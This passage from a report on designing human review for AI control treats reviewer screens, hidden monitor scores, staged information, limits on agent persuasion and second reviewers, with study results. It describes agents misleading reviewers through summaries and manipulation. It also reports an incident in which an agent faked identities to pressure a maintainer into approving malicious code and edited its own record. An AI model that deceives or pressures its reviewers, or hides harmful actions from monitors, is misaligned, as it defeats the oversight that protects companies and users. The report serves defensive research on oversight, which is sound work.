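| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came about in different ways, one of them from reading the code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not reveal this error, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

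Participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Practice may explain some of the improvement. The defects also varied greatly in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%, so the overall rate of 39% is weak evidence of how often reviewers would catch harmful actions.

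If the screen shows the question "Have you checked this case?", reviewers who have checked the wrong thing will truthfully answer yes. It is better to ask reviewers what would make the action harmful, and then what they found when they looked for it.

### The full record or a summary

An agent's full record can run to hundreds of steps, and a summary short enough to read may leave out the step that matters. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this trade-off in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), using a web-browsing agent in three experiments with 12 people each.

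In the first experiment, people had the agent's full record, with short summaries of groups of steps. They found it long and repetitive, and they missed small errors that changed the result. One task was to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, but only three people noticed. In another task, the agent's log listed three items added to a shopping basket, and the participant believed it although the browser showed only two.

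The next experiment tried shorter displays. People identified 39% of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the steps had seemed reasonable, and a flowchart doesn't show whether each step went well. People took longer with the checklist, at about 525 seconds per task compared with 391. Each display was used with different tasks, so some of the gap may be due to the tasks' difficulty.

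Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then linked the checklist to the full record and compared this with the record alone. With the checklist, people who correctly identified an error took 230 seconds instead of 271, but overall accuracy hardly changed (77% against 73%). When people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it. One possible reason is that the checklist relied on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green tick even if the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

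The reviewer's screen should open with a short list of what the company's systems logged, such as which files the agent changed, what data it read and where it sent anything. Each entry should link to the matching place in the full record. The list should include the steps that created or moved the files involved, since volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved far fewer harmful actions when they could see the history. It should also name anything the agent looked for and couldn't find. A green tick should appear only where the system logs confirm the result.

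Reviewers should see the agent's own summary later in the review. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that many relied on an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it went on to do. This is risky even when the agent is honest, and an agent may also write its summary to win approval.

This design requires engineers to spend time building the logging. It also adds reading time, as the slower decisions in Hossain and colleagues' experiment showed. And a list of logged events leaves out reasons, so an unusual but legitimate action will look worse in the list than it would beside the agent's explanation.

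### Showing or hiding the monitor's score

The simplest design puts the monitor's score at the top of the screen, and some evidence supports it. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues had 12 radiologists read 150 mammography examinations, half of them showing cancer. An AI tool scored suspicious areas from 1 to 100. The radiologists distinguished cancers from healthy cases better with the tool than without it, although the Radiological Society of North America reports no clear difference in catch rate, false alarms or reading time. Dratsch suggests that displaying the probability of each AI output could reduce automation bias, presumably because people could see when the system was unsure.

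But a low score can also reassure people. Taib and colleagues' images included 14 healthy cases in which the AI tool had marked suspicious areas. Readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one case in which the marked areas had scores of 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without the tool, but only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured readers. This patient was healthy, but the same reassurance would be dangerous for a patient with cancer.

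In AI control, a harmful action that an agent has hidden well will probably get a score only just high enough to reach a person. That low score could reassure reviewers in the cases where the company most needs their independent judgement. Reviewers should therefore not see the score or any colleague's verdict until they have recorded their own. The order of the queue can also reveal the score. If the highest-scoring cases always come first, reviewers will soon learn to expect mild cases in the afternoon, so each batch should be in random order.

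Hiding the score wastes some information, but software can recover part of it. Suppose a reviewer separates harmful from harmless cases with a d′ of 2.17, as before, and the monitor's scores separate the flagged cases with a d′ of 1. If their errors are independent, the best possible combination of the two has:

d′ = √(2.17² + 1²) = 2.39

At the same 5% false alarm rate, the catch rate would rise from 70% to 77%. The reviewer doesn't need to see the score. She records how likely she thinks the action is to be harmful, and the software escalates the case if her estimate and the score together are high enough. The actual gain would probably be smaller, because people and automated checks tend to miss some of the same cases, as they did in the Claude Code trial.

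### Explanations of why the monitor flagged a case

A monitor built on a language model can give a reason for each flag, which could help a reviewer notice when the reason is bad. Explanations have helped in some experiments but not in others.

The most encouraging result comes from a study by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* (2026). Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one category. The radiologists followed these wrong ratings 35% of the time, and 17.5% of the time when they also had a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. But all six used the heatmaps last, after reading the same mammograms in two earlier rounds, so familiarity may account for some of the improvement.

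Written reasoning has helped less. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), doctors who had received a misleading answer from a language model did no better after reading the model's step-by-step reasoning. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, concludes that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Arguments for both sides may not help either. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues with 192 people, those who read AI-written arguments for both possible answers got 73% right, while the AI alone got 75%.

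The difference may be that people use a heatmap to decide where to look but treat a written argument as a reason to stop looking. If so, the screen should show from the start which action the monitor flagged and which files or accounts it affected, but hold back the monitor's reasoning until later. Without that initial information, a reviewer might spend her six minutes just finding the relevant step.

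Pointers can also draw reviewers' attention away from the unmarked parts. In a study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists spent more time on the areas that the AI had marked and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. An agent's harmful step may lie outside the marked part, as in the auditor example, which is another reason to show a file's history beside the flagged action.

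### Recording a verdict before seeing advice

Forensic scientists have a similar problem. An examiner who has already seen a suspect's DNA profile may interpret an unclear sample from the crime scene as a match. *Sequential Unmasking*, a letter about DNA testing, proposed that a case manager should know the circumstances of the case and decide what to test, while the analyst interprets the results without seeing information irrelevant to that task.

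In a later, more detailed version called linear sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the crime-scene sample before seeing the suspect's, then records a conclusion and how confident she is in it. After seeing the suspect's sample, she can make only limited changes to her first analysis.

An expanded version covers other kinds of case information. According to CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, what examiners see and when depends on how relevant and objective the information is and how strongly it could bias them. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) turns these three criteria into a worksheet for laboratories.

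Designers of AI control protocols can copy the order in which this procedure reveals information more easily than they can withhold information as it does. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know whether the suspect has confessed, but a reviewer can't judge a deletion without knowing what the employee asked for. The review software can do the case manager's job by revealing information in stages, starting with the most relevant and objective items.

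Recording a first verdict may not protect it from later advice. The radiologists in Pesapane and colleagues' study followed 36.1% of the wrong AI ratings when they saw the rating before deciding. When they decided first and then saw the AI's rating, they still changed from a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of cases. The two rates measure slightly different things, since radiologists might have made some of the errors in the first group without advice. Even so, the small gap suggests people will readily abandon a verdict they have just recorded.

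A recorded first verdict is still useful because the company can see when advice has changed it. With planted test cases, the company can count how often reviewers switched from a correct verdict to a wrong one after seeing the monitor's score. If this happens often, the company can stop showing reviewers the score.

The company can also ask why a reviewer changed her mind. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms before and after seeing AI output and gave reasons for any change. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence changed, trust was the main reason.

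A reviewer should be able to change a verdict from harmful to harmless only if she can name a fact she didn't have before. If she can't, the case still goes to the approver. Changing a verdict from harmless to harmful should need no justification, because a miss usually does more damage than a false alarm. The approver will get some extra false alarms as a result.

The procedure also takes time. If it adds one minute to each of the 180 cases that people read after sorting, reviewers need three more hours a day. With seven reviewers each available for five hours a day, this raises the load from 71% to 80% of their available time. The company could instead use the procedure only for the 30 held cases and a random tenth of the other 150, which would add 45 minutes a day.

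### One deleted folder

Suppose an employee asks an agent to free up space on the finance team's shared drive. The agent deletes a folder of 212 files and reports that all of them had copies in the archive. But 14 of the files, which contain records of disputed payments, have no other copy. The monitor flags the deletion with a score of 34 out of 100 and the comment "bulk deletion, probably routine clean-up". The company keeps deleted files for 30 days, so the case goes into the batch for later review.

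If the screen opens with the score, the comment and the agent's note, the reviewer will probably expect to find copies. She picks three deleted files at random and looks for them in the archive. The chance that all three are there is:

198/212 × 197/211 × 196/210 = 81%

She would therefore miss the problem about four times in five, and she would feel that she had checked.

A staged screen would present the same case like this:

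| Stage | What the reviewer sees | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The employee's request, the exact command, and the system's list of deleted files with owners and dates last opened | Writes down what would make the deletion harmful, looks for it, and records a verdict and her confidence |
| 2 | The agent's note | Compares its claims with the system's logs |
| 3 | The monitor's score and comment | Keeps her verdict or changes it, naming any new fact |

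In the first stage, the reviewer writes that the deletion would be harmful if any file had no other copy or if someone was still using it. Checking three files can't show whether every file has a copy, so she has the software compare the whole list with the archive. It finds the 14 missing files. She opens two of them, sees the payment disputes, and notices that a colleague in finance used one the previous week. She marks the deletion harmful with 90% confidence.

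The agent's note then turns out to be wrong about the 14 files. The monitor's low score adds no new facts, so she doesn't change her verdict. The approver has at most 30 days to recover the files.

The staged screen would have slowed the reviewer down if the deletion had been legitimate. Suppose the employee had moved copies of the 14 files to another drive that morning, and the agent had mentioned this in its note. The reviewer would have recorded a wrong first verdict and spent several minutes on a concern that one sentence could have addressed. Finding the copies on the other drive would still give her the new fact she needs to change the verdict.

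## Limiting the AI's chances to persuade its reviewers

Even an honest summary can bias a reviewer, and an agent working against its operators would write whatever was most likely to get its action approved. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes a case against relying on ordinary human oversight, in which manipulation by a model's outputs is one of the predictable failures. The software company can reduce this risk by deciding how much an agent may tell its reviewers, when, and through which channels.

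### Honest argument, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, and much of it is harmless. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion is open about its goal, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and works only if those reasons survive scrutiny. Manipulation gets around a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief.

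In the payments case, the agent would be arguing honestly if it pointed to a real line of code that combines sales with payments. It would be manipulating the reviewer if it wrote that forty colleagues will miss their bonuses unless someone approves the command in five minutes, because the deadline doesn't affect whether the report needs payment data. It would be deceiving the reviewer if it wrote that the report uses payment data while knowing that it doesn't.

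A reviewer usually can't tell deception from an honest mistake. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had students discuss five questions with an AI model. For some students, the researchers had told the model to argue for the wrong answer at least four times out of five. These students learned the right answer after each conversation, so they knew the advice was bad. But when they rated possible reasons for it on a seven-point scale, they scored accidental errors (5.7) almost as high as deliberate instructions to mislead them (5.9).

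Reviewers should judge whether a claim is true and relevant, not why the agent made it. They need to check honest-sounding arguments too, because an agent can mislead with true statements. For example, it might truthfully write that it has read customer tables before without causing trouble.

### How far AI systems move people

Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. People gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. They then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side, or read cards that made a one-sided case. In one version of the chat, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In the other, they gave it the same hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

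Compared with the cards, the model was most effective in finance and least effective in health. In the policy chats, 30.3% of its responses contained a manipulative tactic when the researchers had asked it to use such tactics, and 8.8% did when they hadn't. Yet it was about as successful at changing people's views either way. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less success, though they may not have caused it. A filter that removed pressure tactics from an agent's notes might therefore leave the notes with most of their persuasive power.

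Much of an AI's persuasive power seems to come from how much information it gives. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point.

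The most persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62% of the time when told to use information and 78% of the time with other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combinations made 22 claims per conversation, of which 30% (six or seven) were inaccurate, compared with an average of about six claims, of which 16% (about one) were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims may not be what persuades people, since telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

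People don't seem to notice when a persuader makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that it had lied. In the same study, AI models moved opinions by about 14 points, while elite competitive debaters moved them by about 8.

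Opinions on politics have no answer key, so another experiment by Jones and colleagues is closer to a reviewer's job. They gave 420 students 30 questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and then offered AI advice on five of them. The last of the five was the question that the student had been most confidently right about, and the AI always argued for the wrong answer. About half of the students discussed the questions with GPT-4.5. The table shows how many of them gave up their correct answer:

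| | The AI had been right four times before | The AI had been wrong four times before |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer each time | 67% | 21% |
| Students never learned the right answer | 38% | 48% |

The AI's track record made no significant difference when students got no feedback. With feedback, they learned to distrust the bad assistant, but they also trusted the good one enough to follow its wrong advice two times out of three. An agent that behaves well for months could earn similar trust and then use it to get one harmful action approved.

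### What carries over to trained reviewers

The sizes of these effects don't carry over to trained reviewers. Participants had little at stake, and Jones and colleagues told theirs not to consult outside sources, whereas a reviewer can check the logs and the code and phone someone. A ten-point shift on an opinion scale is also different from a changed verdict on whether a command is harmful.

Even the pattern of results may differ in this job. Akbulut and colleagues found that success in one domain was a poor predictor of success in another, and none of their domains resembled reading an agent's commands. Results also varied by country, and India differed from the other two in 22 of 24 comparisons. The company therefore can't learn from published results how persuadable its reviewers are.

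The reasons people are persuadable should carry over better to reviewers, who also face more claims than they can check and seldom learn which ones were false. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, an average AI message had 294 words and about six checkable claims. A reviewer who spent a minute on each would use up her six minutes before looking at anything the agent hadn't mentioned. Training may not solve this, since the doctors in Pakistan followed wrong advice after a 20-hour course on AI.

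The effects of AI persuasion fade, but that doesn't help a reviewer who gives her verdict minutes after reading the agent's note. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Even a modest persuasive effect could let many more harmful actions through. Suppose that persuasive notes lower reviewers' suspicion of harmful cases by half a standard deviation and have no effect on harmless ones. The average harmful case then lies 1.67 standard deviations above the average harmless one instead of 2.17, while the cut-off stays at 1.645. The catch rate falls from 70% to 51%, and the company catches 1.5 harmful actions a day instead of 2.1. The false alarm rate stays at 5%, so the only sign of the problem in the approver's daily work would be slightly fewer real cases.

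### The agent that pressed a maintainer for approval

In July 2026, an AI agent tried to win over a real reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running agents on a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

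In the most serious case, the agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. A maintainer of such a project has to approve changes, much as a reviewer does. The agent researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer for approval. When someone publicly challenged the request, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

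AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off some safety filters. Some of the tasks also contained mistakes that made them seem impossible to solve as intended. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that outside experts disagree about how to interpret the behaviour. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute stresses that the agents had instructions to hack. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more concerned that agents from several companies keep taking routes that nobody authorised.

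One refusal is weak evidence of how often people would resist such pressure. AISI writes that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. But the incident shows that an agent can try to influence a reviewer through what appear to be other people, and can change the record the reviewer relies on. A rule that limits only the agent's official note would not prevent either.

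### Limiting contact with the agent

Researchers have tested some of the possible protections on people, but none of the tests involved trained reviewers judging an agent's actions. The others are supported only by reasoning:

| Protection | Tested on people against AI persuasion? |
|---|---|
| No live conversation | Yes, with students and the general public |
| Remove the agent's reasons | Yes, but only together with removing conversation |
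| Delay the agent's reasons | No, only with ordinary advice |
| Limit the length of its messages | Yes, but only together with slower replies |
| Make it fill in a fixed form | No |
| Take facts from independent logs | No |
| Allow contact only through official channels | No |
| Tell people about its persuasive goal | Yes, in one conversation per person |
| Have a second AI warn people | Yes, with 120 people |

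The case for banning live conversation is fairly strong. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with AI were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, so switching to a written message would remove about a third of the effect. A reviewer who can't question the agent loses a quick way to clear up a misunderstanding, but the company could have an engineer who has no say in the verdict put the question to the agent and pass on only what can be checked, such as the location of a file.

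Removing the agent's reasons as well may reduce its influence further. Some students in Jones and colleagues' experiment saw only a one-line message stating the AI's answer. Of these, 17% gave up their correct answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

Withholding the AI's reasons until the reviewer has recorded a verdict is a compromise with mixed support. Across Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who started with the right answer were harder to talk out of it when they were more confident. The researchers' model predicts that the AI would persuade 82% of those who were 50% confident and 60% of those who were 90% confident. Examining the evidence first could make a reviewer similarly resistant, if it gives her good grounds for confidence. But the radiologists who recorded their own rating before seeing the AI's wrong one still adopted the AI's rating about a third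 of the time.

Length limits work mainly by reducing the number of claims. Hackenburg and colleagues tested an AI that wrote about 55 words per message instead of 294 and took 92 seconds to reply instead of less than one. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, or roughly 30%. The experiment can't separate the effect of shorter messages from that of slower replies. Each 55-word message contained about two checkable claims, few enough for a reviewer to check, though even a short message can contain a false claim that matters.

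A fixed form makes that claim easier to test. In place of a free-text note, the company could require the agent to fill in four fields:

- the part of the employee's request that calls for this action
- the file or line of code that needs the access
- where any backup or copy is
- what the agent will do if the reviewer refuses

The form has no field for urgency or for the agent's past record. In the payments case, the agent would have to name the line of code that uses payment data. No such line exists, so the software could reject the form before a reviewer saw it. Sometimes a legitimate reason will fit none of the fields, and the company should add a field if this keeps happening.

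The facts beside the form should come from logs that the agent can't edit. Otherwise, a reviewer who checks the agent's note against the logs may just be comparing two things the agent wrote. The AISI agent tried to tidy up its earlier activity, so this is a practical concern. Engineers can have each system send its records to a separate store that agents can't write to. Some fields, such as file names and code comments, will still contain the agent's words, so the screen should mark them as the agent's text.

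Agents should have no way to message reviewers or learn which reviewer has a case. If a message about an open case arrives from anyone else, the reviewer should add it to the record and treat it as a claim to check, even if several people seem to agree. When she needs to ask the employee who set the task, she should look up the number in the company directory and never use contact details from the case.

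This confirms that the reviewer is talking to a real colleague, but he may have spent all day talking to the agent and could repeat its false claims in good faith. She should begin with an open question, such as "What did you ask the agent to do?", before she mentions payment data. If she instead asks whether the access is all right, he may say yes just to get his report finished.

### Warning people about persuasion

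General warnings seem to do little. Jones and colleagues told their students that the advisor might not always be correct and that they should think critically, but many still followed its incorrect advice.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,500 British adults in which a more specific warning worked better. A chatbot that argued for a policy moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. The shift was about the same, 13.1 points, when a label told people they were talking to an AI. It fell to 6.3 points when people also read which position the chatbot would argue for, how it would try to persuade them and that it had instructions to hide this goal.

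The company can't give reviewers such an exact warning, because nobody knows what a misaligned agent is trying to achieve. But it can tell them that the agent wrote the note to get this action approved. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect could weaken with repetition, and a reviewer who sees the same warning on 40 cases a day will probably stop reading it. Examples of misleading notes in training and in planted test cases may hold her attention better than a warning shown on every case.

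A second AI can give warnings specific to each case. *LLM Wardens* tested this with 120 people, who each made four decisions after talking to an AI assistant. In two of the four, the assistant had a hidden goal, such as getting the participant to hire the weaker candidate. Half of the participants had a "warden", a less capable model that read the conversation and couldn't block messages, but sent them private advice when it detected possible manipulation.

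The assistants with hidden goals got the decision they wanted 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% with it. In the scenario closest to AI control, a coding agent tried to get access to the user's whole home folder when it needed only a website project. The warden reduced the agent's success rate by 39 percentage points. It helped least with hiring, where the 19-point reduction was not statistically significant.

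The warden also made people warier of honest assistants, and good outcomes with those assistants fell by 8.6 percentage points. In the hiring scenario, it often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the decision. When honest assistants requested files, people usually offered something narrower, such as a single file, so some of the outcomes counted as failures were sensible caution.

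False warnings matter more when manipulation is rare. Half of the assistants in the experiment had a hidden goal, but only three of the company's 600 daily flagged cases are harmful. If the warden's effects carried over exactly, it would prevent about one harmful approval a day (35% of 3) and cause about 51 wrong decisions on harmless cases (8.6% of 597). The warden would be worthwhile only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm. A ratio of 59 justifies the reviewers' current cut-off, so the warden would be worthwhile by that standard, but a small error in either figure could reverse this conclusion.

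It is also unclear why the warden works. People may have responded to the content of its advice, to the alert itself, or only to knowing it was there. In simulations where other AI models took the users' place, full explanations reduced the adversary's success by 23 percentage points more than a fixed warning did, but the simulated users followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did.

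Wardens would probably help the company more if it gave them to employees who talk to agents all day, since the experiment tested that situation. If reviewers also use a warden, its comments should appear only after they give their first verdict, for the same reasons as the monitor's score. The warden also shouldn't run on the same model as the agent.

### Clearing harmless cases without the agent's explanation

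One objection to all these limits is that the agent's explanation is often true. Nearly all flagged cases are harmless, and sometimes only the agent has explained why, as with the copies an employee had moved to another drive. Without its explanation, reviewers will escalate more of these cases.

Some evidence from Jones and colleagues supports this objection. On the first four questions, among students who got no feedback and disagreed with the AI, 81% changed their answer after a conversation with it when it was right, and 48% did when it was wrong. Among those who saw only the AI's answer, 25% changed theirs when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. The AI's reasons misled many students, but without those reasons students were no more likely to change their answer when the AI was right than when it was wrong.

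These rates give a rough estimate for the company's queue. Reading all 600 cases, its reviewers initially mark about 30 harmless and 2.1 harmful actions as harmful. If they could then read the agent's explanations and freely change their minds, and did so as often as the students, they would withdraw about 24 of the false alarms but also one of the two correct catches. If a miss is 59 times as bad as a false alarm, losing that catch outweighs avoiding the false alarms, and the company would be better off hiding the explanations completely.

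Showing reviewers the AI's explanation could be worthwhile if they need a new fact to change a verdict from harmful to harmless. Suppose that they can confirm three-quarters of the honest explanations in the logs or by phone, and that they wrongly accept one false explanation in ten. They would withdraw about 22 false alarms and miss about 0.2 more harmful actions, or about 107 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. The reviewer uses the explanation to decide where to look and bases her verdict on what she finds there. If she can't confirm the explanation, she escalates.

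Those last two shares are guesses, but the company can measure them with planted test cases. The test team can attach a plain note to half of the harmful plants and a persuasive note with a false claim to the other half, then compare the catch rates. It would need about 350 plants of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%. At 27 plants a day, that would take 26 days. The team can also plant harmless cases with true explanations to measure how many false alarms the notes help to clear.

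When the software reveals a harmful plant, it should also show the reviewer which claim was false, since the students in Jones and colleagues' study needed such feedback to learn to discount a bad assistant. Feedback also made the students trust the reliable assistant more, which is another reason to report the results for harmless plants only in the monthly summary.

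## Using second reviewers and blinding them to the first verdict

A reviewer who reads independent logs and has no contact with the agent will still miss some harmful cases. A second person can read the same cases, but how much this helps depends on whether both people miss the same harmful ones and on what the company does when they disagree.

### How much a second reader adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of harmful cases, and either can refuse an action. A harmful action then gets through only if both miss it. If their misses are independent, this happens in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases, so the pair catches 91%.

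In practice, two people's misses tend to coincide. The correlation between them, ρ (the same letter as the load in the queueing formula, but unrelated to it), is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both people always miss the same cases. If each reviewer's miss rate is q, then:

P(both miss) = q² + ρq(1 − q)

Suppose each reviewer scores 1 for missing a harmful case and 0 for catching it. The correlation between their scores is (P(both miss) − q²) / (q(1 − q)), where q is each reviewer's miss rate. If q is 0.3 and the correlation is 0.5, both reviewers miss 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 19.5% of harmful cases. The pair therefore catches 80.5%, compared with 70% for one reviewer and 91% for two independent reviewers, so the correlation halves the gain from adding a second reviewer.

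Misses can be correlated even if the reviewers never influence each other, because some cases are hard for everyone. Suppose each reviewer misses 5% of the easier half of harmful cases and 55% of the harder half, or 30% overall. Then 0.25% of the easier cases and about 30% of the harder ones get past both reviewers. The pair catches 85% of all harmful cases, and a third reviewer would raise this only to 92%. An agent that hides its traces well would produce such hard cases.

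The second reader also adds reading time and false alarms. If two people read all 600 flagged cases, reading time doubles from 60 to 120 hours a day. If their false alarms are independent, the share of harmless cases that at least one of them escalates rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, or from 30 to 58 cases a day.

The company could get part of the benefit without the extra reading. If a single reviewer with a d′ of 2.17 lowered her cut-off until her false alarm rate was 9.75%, she would catch about 81% of harmful cases. Two independent reviewers would catch 91%. But if their misses have a correlation of 0.5 and their false alarms are independent, they do no better than the single reviewer with the lower cut-off and take twice as long. If their false alarms are as correlated as their misses, the pair catches about four percentage points more harmful cases than a single reviewer with the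 same false alarm rate.

### Either, both or a tie-break

The gain also depends on the rule for combining verdicts. If the reviewers are independent, the software company can expect these results:

| Rule | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Harmful cases caught per day, of 3 | Harmless cases escalated per day, of 597 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 70% | 5% | 2.1 | 30 |
| Either can refuse | 91% | 9.75% | 2.7 | 58 |
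| Both must refuse | 49% | 0.25% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| A third person breaks ties | 78% | 0.7% | 2.4 | 4 |

Blocking an action only when both reviewers refuse it gives a lower catch rate than having one reviewer. A company could introduce this rule by accident, for example by asking reviewers to get a colleague's agreement before raising a concern with the approver.

The tie-break looks attractive because it beats a single reviewer on both measures. It takes about six more hours of reading a day than the other two-person rules because the first two reviewers disagree on about 58 cases. Compared with letting either reviewer refuse an action, it avoids about 143 false alarms for each additional harmful action it lets through. Leaving aside the extra reading, it is the better rule if a miss is less than about 143 times as bad as a false alarm.

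However, a tie-break does badly on hard cases, because the third reviewer is also likely to miss them. In the example with an easier and a harder half, a tie-break catches 71% of harmful cases, barely more than a single reviewer does. Letting either of the first two reviewers refuse the action catches 85%. One suspicious reviewer should be enough to stop an action that could do severe and permanent damage.

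### Why people relax when someone else is checking

These calculations assume that people read as carefully in pairs as alone. But people often put less effort into a shared task, which psychologists call social loafing. It tends to be worse when nobody can tell who contributed what, or when the other person seems good at the job.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, compared 48 students who worked alone in a flight simulator with 48 two-person crews. An automated aid told them when to act, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their other instruments were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. A second crew member made no significant difference to either number. The co-pilots also had multiplication problems to solve, so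 they weren't watching the whole time, but most people who check someone else's work have other tasks too.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), by Dietlind Cymek, measured loafing more directly. Participants checked an automated system's work alongside other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some participants with partners believed that only the team's result would count. They made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the two partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Others with partners expected feedback on their individual performance. They checked about as much as people working alone, and two of them together found more failures than one person did.

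If loafing cut each reviewer's catch rate by a quarter, from 70% to 52.5%, two independent reviewers would catch 77%. The company would have doubled its reading time to gain 7 percentage points, instead of the 21 it would gain without loafing. Scoring each reviewer on planted test cases should help prevent loafing, provided that reviewers know they are being scored.

A different problem in hospitals is that the second check often isn't independent of the first. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of these doses. Only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as the calculated dose.

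When the rules required nurses to double-check a dose, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors, although the data could not rule out a moderate benefit. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a dose that didn't require it. Nurses may have taken voluntary checks more seriously, but the study was observational, so other differences between the doses could also explain the result.

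The evidence from other industries is thin and mostly discouraging. *Are two-person checks more effective than one-person checks for safety critical tasks* (McMullan, Urwin and colleagues, 2023) found only nine studies outside healthcare, and none showed that two people detected errors better than one. *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 198 people worked in pairs to spot trains on the wrong route. Those who checked independently were more accurate than those who checked together. Reviewers at the software company should therefore read each case separately.

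### The Mayfield fingerprint

In a well-known failure of second checks, the FBI matched a fingerprint to the wrong man after the Madrid train bombings of March 2004. Spanish police sent the FBI digital images of the print, which was on a plastic bag they had connected to the bombings, and the FBI's computer returned a list of 20 candidates, according to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*. An FBI examiner named Green decided that the print belonged to one of them, an American lawyer called Brandon Mayfield. A second examiner, Massey, verified the match, and the head of their unit, Wieners, agreed. So did Kenneth Moses, an independent expert whom Mayfield's lawyers had selected and the court had appointed. The Spanish police, who had disputed the match in April, identified another man, Daoud, as the source of the print, and the FBI withdrew its identification.

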